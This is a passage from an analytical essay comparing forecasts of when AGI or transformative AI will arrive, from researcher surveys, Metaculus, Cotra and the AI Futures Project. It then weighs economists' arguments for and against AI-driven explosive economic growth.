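The clearest example comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), at the time the largest survey of AI researchers. Its 2,778 respondents, surveyed in autumn 2023, had recently published in one of six leading AI venues.

Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 of the researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked a second group of 774 about the full automation of labour, which happens "when all occupations are fully automatable". This means that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility,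 not adoption".

The combined forecasts gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The 69-year gap is very strange, because jobs consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too.

Researchers also gave a much later date for full automation of labour than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2022 and 2016 rounds of the survey. In 2022, they forecast HLMI for 2060 and full automation of labour for 2164. In the 2016 round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, the dates were 2061 and 2138.

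Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only people asked the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about all labour first had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some people may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations or, despite the instructions, given the date when employers would use the machines.

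The method of combining answers may magnify such differences. Grace and colleagues turned each person's estimates into a probability curve and averaged the curves. Suppose 40% of respondents consider full automation almost impossible this century. The other 60% would then have to be about 83% confident, on average, for the combined forecast to reach 50% (0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5). A question that makes a few more people firm doubters could therefore move the date by decades.

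On average, other differences affected the forecast much less than the wording of the milestone did. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and a repeat of the survey a year later gave a date 13 years earlier. People who gave a year for each probability put HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Individual researchers disagreed enormously, so the difference between any two of them may be larger than the effect of the wording.

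An earlier survey suggests that the gap isn't only a matter of wording. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5%, and gave a 50% chance that it could do 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. So respondents expected going from 90% to 99% to take as long as going from 21.5% to 90%. If researchers think the last few tasks are that hard, they should give a later date when a question makes them think about the last few jobs.

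The 2047 date reflects what researchers thought in 2023 when asked in one particular way. They had seen GPT-4 but not the agents that followed. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, has since published a reanalysis and a guide to its methods, but no newer round.

### Two AGI questions on Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus lets anyone predict when an event will happen, and scores people on their accuracy. It has had two AGI questions open since 2020, with quite different rules.

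The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to and explore a video game from the 1980s. The system must also score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the exam and having trained on fewer than ten such exams. This training limit is hard to meet for models that learn from much of the internet, and it has little to do with how useful or dangerous a system would be.

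Under the rules reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the harder question requires an AI to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine. The AI must also average at least 90% on a wide-ranging set of exam questions and do well on programming problems. Finally, it must control a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, so an AI that could do every office job but couldn't assemble the car would fail.

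In late October 2025, the median date was October 2027 for the easier question and June 2033 for the harder one. At one point in 2026, the dates on Metaculus were September 2027 and November 2030, so the gap had narrowed from more than five and a half years to just over three. By the middle of November, the date for the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was April 2030.

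The forecast date for the harder question has moved both earlier and later. It was January 2032 in December 2024 and April 2030 in early 2025, and had moved to 2033 by that October. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found that it was February 2033 on 4 September 2026, the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It then moved almost three years earlier in under three months, returning to where it had been in early 2025.

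The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026 for the easier question, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020. No system had met the question's rules by the end of January 2026.

The Metaculus forecasts also fit together badly. When the median date for weak AGI was September 2027, forecasters expected superintelligence 28 months later, in about January 2030, which was ten months before the median date for the harder AGI question. However, we can't simply add medians, and far fewer people had answered the superintelligence question. Forecasters could also think that an AI might be superhuman at science before it can build a model car, as the harder AGI question requires.

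### Cotra's revisions

Cotra's 2020 report defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth and gave a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved the median to about 2040, partly because she was using a more specific and somewhat lower threshold. The earlier date therefore reflected both new beliefs about AI and a different milestone, even though the term stayed the same.

In January 2026, Cotra responded in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to the suggestion that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. She wrote that we do not "have AGI already", and she wanted people to set out clearer milestones instead of arguing about the word.

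She soon had to revise a much more concrete forecast, that by the end of 2026 the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours at a 50% success rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she writes that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She doesn't take that number literally, because METR had few very long tasks to test models on.

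### How the AI 2027 forecasts moved

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a world in which AI automates coding and then its own development during 2027, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, meaning they thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of it. Many readers nevertheless took 2027 as their forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander answers "Sort of no" to the question of whether they really expected things to move so fast.

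When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. Eli Lifland, another co-author, had a median of 2031 for AGI and 2030 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding version of the Automated Coder. The forecasting models behind the scenario gave earlier dates than Lifland did. In AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland's version of one model gave 2027 for the superhuman coder, but an update a month later gave 2029.

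The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By January 2026, Lifland's median forecast for TED-AI, the project's version of AGI, was 2035.

Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, after coding agents had improved faster than it expected, and moved its medians for TED-AI by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the Automated Coder roughly another half a year earlier.

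The AI Futures Project clarified that its August forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. It admits that it had been unclear about this. Its supporting documents implied that the earlier dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Some of the change in the forecasts between April and August could therefore come from people answering a slightly different question.

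The project's forecasts moved sharply in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development considerably. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They took METR's findings to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

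The table gives the dates for each milestone. For the superhuman AI researcher, it gives the year in which the forecasters expect the milestone.

| Who | When asked | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference attendees | 2018 | AI can do 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
| Conference attendees | 2018 | AI can do 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI, somewhat lower bar | About 2040 |
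| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Easier AGI question | October 2027 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | Harder AGI question | June 2033 |
| Metaculus | November 2026 | Harder AGI question | April 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
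| Lifland | April 2025 | AGI | 2031 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| Lifland | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Early 2032 |
| Lifland | January 2026 | TED-AI | January 2035 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2033 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
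| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | TED-AI | November 2028 |
| All the project's forecasters | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Within the AI Futures Project, the forecast date can depend more on the forecaster than on the milestone. In August, Kokotajlo's dates for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were only a year apart, while his and Lifland's dates for the Automated Coder were more than two years apart. The choice of milestone hardly changes the date because they expect AI that automates coding to soon build AI that can do everything else, which puts all the later milestones close together. A forecaster who expects progress to stay steady, or adoption to be slow, would spread the same milestones over decades.

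Lifland guessed in an exchange on the AI Futures Project's blog that the biggest difference between him and Kokotajlo over the Automated Coder, apart from the model's settings, was "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo feels that the progress of coding agents will lead to full automation in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer. Both are also very unsure. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

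Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the November update goes in the right direction but too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also lists six things people mean by a timeline, including the arrival of a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point of no return, and the death of all humans. A forecaster could be right about when the ability arrives and wrong about all the others.

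The condition about slowdowns matters more in November than in August because the forecasters now call for a pause. If governments or companies followed their advice, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher and the conditional forecast would still not be wrong.

### Who underestimated AI

Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts for *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have a tested record of unusually accurate predictions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

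The forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best model would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but by September the best score was 94%.

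This is good evidence that generally careful forecasters can be badly wrong about AI. It is weaker evidence for trusting company leaders, because somebody who always predicts very fast progress, perhaps to help raise money, will look wise whenever progress is fast.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts and superforecasters repeatedly, shows the same bias. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to get 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure on one set of those problems. The problems change over time, so later sets could be harder.

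The panel's best-known result is harder to use. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and finding cures for cancer, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A critic pointed out that the institute had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. An expert certain that rapid progress wouldn't happen might still expect 23% of the others to say that it had. The institute corrected the wording in its report.

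Grace and colleagues' respondents also greatly underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics. They gave even odds that AI could solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem less than three years after the survey. Oddly, the respondents had expected this milestone later than HLMI, although machines that did *every* task better than people would surely be excellent at mathematics.

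The AI Futures Project has, unusually, graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that the scenario's measurable parts were happening at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, a development expected to take ten months would take about fifteen. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimate was 70% to 90%. They also found that some predictions were clearly wrong. The public paid less attention to AI than they had predicted, at least in the survey they had chosen to measure it, and China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

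The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction. Actual uplift had reached only 17% of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since risen above the scenario's prediction, and revenue at least shows that customers find the models useful.

Then in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's report that the acceleration of research due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, it had been one of their larger misses. Some of that change must be real, since the models improved a great deal. But METR's estimate was uncertain, and the low end of its range would put the acceleration behind schedule again. It seems too early to count this as a success for *AI 2027*.

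### From good forecasts of benchmarks to forecasts of transformation

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later, though the later group was very slightly more accurate. If people who expect AGI soon were consistently better at predicting benchmarks, that would be a reason to take their dates more seriously.

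This makes sense if the two groups disagree mainly about what follows from high scores. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Two people with these views could make identical predictions for every benchmark next year and still have different timelines, because one expects high scores to lead quickly to automated research and the other expects a long series of further obstacles.

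The two kinds of forecast can also err in opposite directions. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for AI companies' revenue. The benchmark results alone would have been a reason to lengthen her timelines, even though the revenue was a reason to shorten them.

A model's time horizon can vary widely with the tasks used to measure it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check as on METR's tasks, but only a third to a half as long on a random selection of the work inside AI companies. A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about six working weeks on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on ordinary company work. A forecaster who predicted METR's number perfectly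 could still be wrong by a factor of two or three about ordinary company work and by a factor of 20 about the easily checked tasks.

Accurate benchmark forecasts are still some evidence that a forecaster understands how fast AI is improving. Anyone who expected AI to be bad at mathematics until 2045 has probably underestimated that speed and should bring forward their date for a milestone like the Automated Coder. Their date for a change in society should move less, since it also depends on adoption, laws and physical work. Revenue is a better guide to societal change than benchmarks are, because customers have to find a use for AI before they pay for it. But AI revenue of $100 billion a year would be only about a thousandth of the world's output, so a forecaster could predict it correctly and still know very little about the rest of the economy.

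Some forecasters who expect AGI don't expect it to be transformative in Cotra's sense. On Metaculus, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year. That would be more than double the usual rate, but far below the 30% in Cotra's definition and below Nadella's 10%. The median comes from only 35 people.

Few forecasts of transformative AI have reached their target dates. Karnofsky's forecast of an "at least 10%" chance by 2036 has about ten years left, and even then a single outcome couldn't show whether 10% was the right probability.

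## Whether highly capable AI would speed up economic growth

Forecasters who agree on when AI will outperform people at most tasks can still disagree about whether the economy will then grow by 3% or 30% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects estimates that AI will add anywhere from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. This disagreement matters more than any other for whether useful AI, or even AGI, will also be transformative.

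### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize that year. The paper uses Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how cost savings on one task affect the whole economy. If a task accounts for 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 2% of 10%, or 0.2%. To estimate the effect of AI, we therefore need to know what share of tasks it will affect and how much it will save on each.

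Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the inputs:

- AI could help with about 20% of the tasks that American workers do.
- Firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years. That is 4.6% of all tasks.
- AI would cut labour costs by 27% on each of them. Labour is a little over half of the total cost, so the overall saving is about 15%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. A later version of the paper lowered the ten-year figure to 0.66%. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

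All three inputs describe the AI of 2023 or earlier. The first depends on what people thought models like GPT-4 could help with, the second comes from a study of computer vision, and the third comes from early experiments with chatbots. AI has become far more capable since then, so the first and third inputs are probably much too low. The second is harder to update because it depends on prices and how firms work as well as on what AI can do.

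Suppose AI could help with 40% of tasks, firms automated half of those, and labour costs on the automated tasks fell by half. Productivity would then rise by about 5.7% over ten years, or a little over half a percentage point a year. This is eight times Acemoglu's estimate but still far short of an industrial revolution. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same kind of formula to their own reading of the evidence and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year.

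No inputs could make this formula produce explosive growth. Even if AI did every task and labour cost nothing, productivity would rise by only about 57% over a decade, or 4.6% a year. Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes, but it holds each task's share of the economy fixed, and the calculation leaves out new products and faster science. The formula is a reasonable way to estimate how much chatbots might raise productivity in existing offices, but not what would happen if AI could do nearly all work.

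### How bottleneck tasks limit output

Whether highly capable AI would speed up economic growth depends partly on the tasks it can't do, which Jones (2026) calls "weak links" in *AI and Our Economic Future*. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can calculate very quickly, but a person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

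A hypothetical economy builds only houses. Each house requires 100 tasks in fixed proportion, and 100 workers, one per task, build one house a day. If AI takes over 50 of the tasks and does as much of them as anyone wants for free, the 50 workers it replaces move to the remaining tasks. Each of those tasks then has two workers, so the economy builds two houses a day. If AI does 90 tasks, each of the remaining ten has ten workers, and output is ten houses a day. If it does 99, all 100 workers do the last task, and output is 100 houses a day.

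In general, automating a share *a* of the tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − *a*). If software were 2% of the economy, making it free and unlimited would raise output by only about 2%.

This example supports both sides of the dispute. If AI took over one task a year, output would grow by 1% in the first year and 2% in the 51st. Growth would reach 11% in the 91st year but wouldn't pass 30% until the 97th. An economist who studied only the first sixty years would find nothing unusual and might reasonably conclude that automation has modest effects. But someone who expected AI to take over all the tasks would be right to expect an enormous change at the end.

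The example assumes that replaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If the first 50 stayed at home instead, the economy would still build one house a day. The result also depends on whether AI can eventually do every task. If it can never do five of them, moving workers can raise output at most twentyfold, and growth from automation stops once AI has taken over the others.

Fixed proportions are also a strict assumption, because people can often use more of what is cheap in place of what is scarce. A builder who is short of carpenters can buy more factory-made parts. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive a more general formula, which multiplies output by

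(1 / (1 − *a*))^(1 / (1 − σ))

for values of σ between 0 and 1. When σ is 0.5, we square the earlier result.

| Share of tasks automated | Output with fixed proportions | Output when σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 50% | 2x | 4x |
| 90% | 10x | 100x |
| 99% | 100x | 10,000x |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for σ, but that range comes from studies of how easily machines replace workers in general. Nobody has measured how easily AI's output could make up for the last few tasks that only people can do. The formula also assumes unlimited AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, far too few to make labour free.

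### Why Jones expects the gains to come late

Jones accepts that AI could eventually speed up growth, but argues that this requires automating the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates the delay by examining how automation has affected American growth. It finds that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have. On this view, automating a task helps mainly because machines then improve at it faster than people would, so the benefit builds up over many years.

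Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's model suggests output will be 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) finds the case for a slow start strong and stresses that this case doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down.

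The dates are less robust than the argument. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, machines everywhere improve as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts at least 30% by then, because it predicts earlier automation than Jones is willing to consider. How fast machines replaced people in the past is a poor guide to how fast AI will do so if AI can learn most jobs within a few years of each other.

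### The argument for explosive growth

The formula in the house-building example fails when AI does all 100 tasks, because it then divides by zero. Workers no longer limit output, so something else must. The argument for explosive growth is about what happens at or near this point.

An economy can reinvest its output in more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, the economy could expand its workforce by building them. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed economic models of this kind of automation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. Automating research and development would speed up the change, but might not cause it alone. An AI company that automated all of its research could therefore make very fast progress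 without speeding up economic growth, unless the resulting AI could also do the work of producing goods.

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising to at least 30% above its previous peak within a year. They give three arguments that AI could cause it.

The most important argument is that doubling the economy's inputs could more than double its output. If we build a second copy of every factory, with the machines and AI workers to run it, we should get twice as much output. Some of the AI workers would also do research, which would improve technology. Ideas get harder to find, so by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, doubling research effort eventually makes technology only about 1.25 times as productive. But twice the inputs with technology 1.25 times as productive gives 2.5 times the output. The economy can reinvest the extra output, so the next doubling comes sooner.

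Growth would still accelerate if copying everything didn't quite double output. With technology held fixed, doubling the inputs needs to raise output by a factor of only about 1.6, since better technology multiplies that by 1.25, for a total of 2. If doubling the inputs raises output by less than that, as could happen if land or energy is scarce, each doubling of output takes longer than the one before.

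The second argument is that AI workers might be cheap enough to produce in vast numbers, which could speed up growth even without better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the hardware for one AI worker might cost about $15,000, based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. At that price, the economy could grow 30% a year by saving a fifth of its output, which is quite normal. But if the brain does ten times as much computation, as higher estimates suggest, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow that fast. The price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years. These costs don't include robots, so the estimate is too low for physical work.

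The third argument is that quickly automating most tasks would cause a burst of growth even if the increase in output happened only once. A tenfold increase means growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years, or 8% a year if it takes thirty.

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. A later survey cites this as the chance of explosive growth if researchers develop AI that can broadly replace human labour. That is a weaker forecast, because it leaves out the chance that nobody builds such AI.

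Formal models can give much higher growth figures than their creators expect. A model by Erdil and others at Epoch AI produces 30% annual growth in world output by 2035 under its default settings, but Erdil has said he doesn't expect growth like that in the US over the next ten years. In another model, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation within twenty years raises growth to about 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. AI Frontiers describes the gap between Korinek's and Acemoglu's figures as 25-fold, but this compares an annual rate with a ten-year total, and the gap between the annual rates is about 250-fold.

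### Objections to explosive growth

One objection is that research has bottlenecks too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research in which some tasks need people. Productivity rises quickly on the automated tasks, but the human tasks make up a growing share of the real cost of research and eventually set its pace. For research to keep speeding up in this model, AI must also become more efficient to run, not just more capable. Efficiency gains let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, which has the same effect as population growth. Without these gains, the number of researchers is fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find.

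Bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth, though. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

People may also need to check what AI does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth is the cost of human verification, which many models ignore. Suppose AI does every task for free, but checking the work takes a person a tenth as long as doing it used to. Output can then rise at most tenfold, just as if AI had automated 90% of tasks. This objection is serious for work such as medicine, where an error may be hard to spot and harmful if missed. It is weaker for tasks that are easy to check automatically, and AI might learn to do more of the checking.

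Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a problem like this could prevent explosive growth. If AI were unreliable enough that people still had to do 25% of tasks, and σ were about 1/3, their formula would give an eightfold rise in output. Spread over twenty years, that is about 11% growth a year. They think both assumptions are rather pessimistic.

A lack of natural resources seems less likely to stop growth early. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and towns and cities occupy only 1.5% of habitable land. If these limits allowed a hundredfold increase in output, the economy could grow 30% a year for more than 17 years before reaching them. But the economy may not be able to use these resources that quickly. Building power stations takes time, and the fastest sustained growth Erdil and Besiroglu cite, during China's rise, was around 10% a year.

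Governments could also hold AI back. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that they could do so worldwide for decades, because any country that allowed AI would gain hugely. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery during the industrial revolution, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints until the government gave up. Regulation could instead aim to slow the adoption of AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that gradual adoption of a transformative technology may be best for society when its harms are uncertain.

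Finally, even a huge change in what people can buy might not produce huge growth figures. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) argues that theory alone reveals little about how full automation would affect measured growth once new products are taken into account. Growth statistics give more weight to the things people spend more on. If AI made most goods nearly free, people might spend most of their money on a few things whose supply grew slowly, such as seaside houses, and measured growth could stay modest. Erdil and Besiroglu think statistical agencies would be unlikely to miss a change this large, partly because counting free online services would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to past US growth.

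They judge each of the main objections unlikely to succeed. But together, the objections can still make failure quite likely, even though many of them depend on the same question of how well the economy can work around the tasks AI can't do. This helps explain why they give only even odds after finding fault with so many objections.

### What economists and AI experts forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public whether highly capable AI would speed up economic growth. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. Only a few per cent of the experts invited took part, but the economists' answers hardly changed when Karger and colleagues reweighted them to resemble everyone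 they had invited.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. AI counts as able to do something only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, but it doesn't need to have been adopted.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
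| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize; help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

Economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress, almost the same as the AI experts' 62%. The public gave 59% and superforecasters 55%. This is strong evidence against economists expecting ordinary growth because they haven't noticed how fast AI is improving.

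Their growth forecasts were still close to the recent trend. The table shows median forecasts for average annual US growth over the five years leading up to each date. The overall forecasts allow for all three scenarios.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
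| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An extra percentage point of annual growth makes a considerable difference over a generation. Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would be worth $54.7 trillion in 2050 on the economists' rapid forecasts, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion on their overall forecasts. An economy of that size would still be recognisable. America has grown quickly before, averaging about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973.

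The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies take decades to spread. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of chips and electricity. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed roughly half of the fall to AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also reports that respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs. Several economists doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

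Economists and AI experts were much less sure about growth in the rapid scenario than their median forecasts suggest. The typical economist saw a 10% chance that growth in 2050 would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. For AI experts, those bounds were 2.3% and 9.3%.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

After comparing published forecasts, Cunningham concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". There are good reasons to agree. Acemoglu put the share of tasks AI would affect within ten years at 4.6%, while Korinek and Suh assumed it would do all tasks within twenty. If they had agreed about how much AI would do and when, their growth forecasts would have been much closer.

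Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about their economists. They turned each person's forecasts into a probability curve, combined the curves, and measured where the spread came from. For growth in 2030, the variance, a standard measure of spread, divides as follows:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
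| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

About 80% of the spread therefore comes from individual economists' own uncertainty, and the rest comes from disagreement between them. Nearly all of that disagreement is about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. The figures for 2050 are similar, with 19.4% of the spread coming from disagreement about these effects and 0.3% from disagreement about the level of AI.

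Some of the 16.1% is probably disagreement about AI as well. Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so an economist who expected slow progress and one who expected moderate progress could look as if they disagreed about economics. Combining them probably makes little difference, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. A bigger problem, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that people may have interpreted the rapid scenario differently. AI that does 90% of tasks and AI that does 99% both surpass people at most tasks, but in the house-building example the second gives ten times as much output as the first.

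The 0.3% figure is low partly because the economists expect rapid AI progress to add only modestly to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, a 13-point difference in its probability changes the average forecast by only 0.13 percentage points. If rapid progress meant 30% growth, the same difference would change the forecast by more than 3.5 percentage points, and disagreement about AI would matter much more.

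Cunningham and Karger et al. can therefore both be right about the people they studied. Some published forecasts assume full automation, and others assume very little. The surveyed economists mostly held less extreme views about AI, and expected little change in growth even in the rapid scenario. Convincing them that AI will improve faster would probably not change their growth forecasts much. Some direct evidence for this comes from a separate expert panel that answered similar questions in February 2026. The panel gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts.

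### How the forecasts compare with tests of transformation

None of the four groups expects AI to pass Cotra's test of 30% growth, even in the rapid scenario. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3% for 2050 would just pass Nadella's test of 5% for developed countries, but the economists' forecast of 3.5% wouldn't. Even the top of the AI experts' range, 9.3%, is below Nadella's figure of 10% for the world. These forecasts are for the US, whose growth could differ from the world's.

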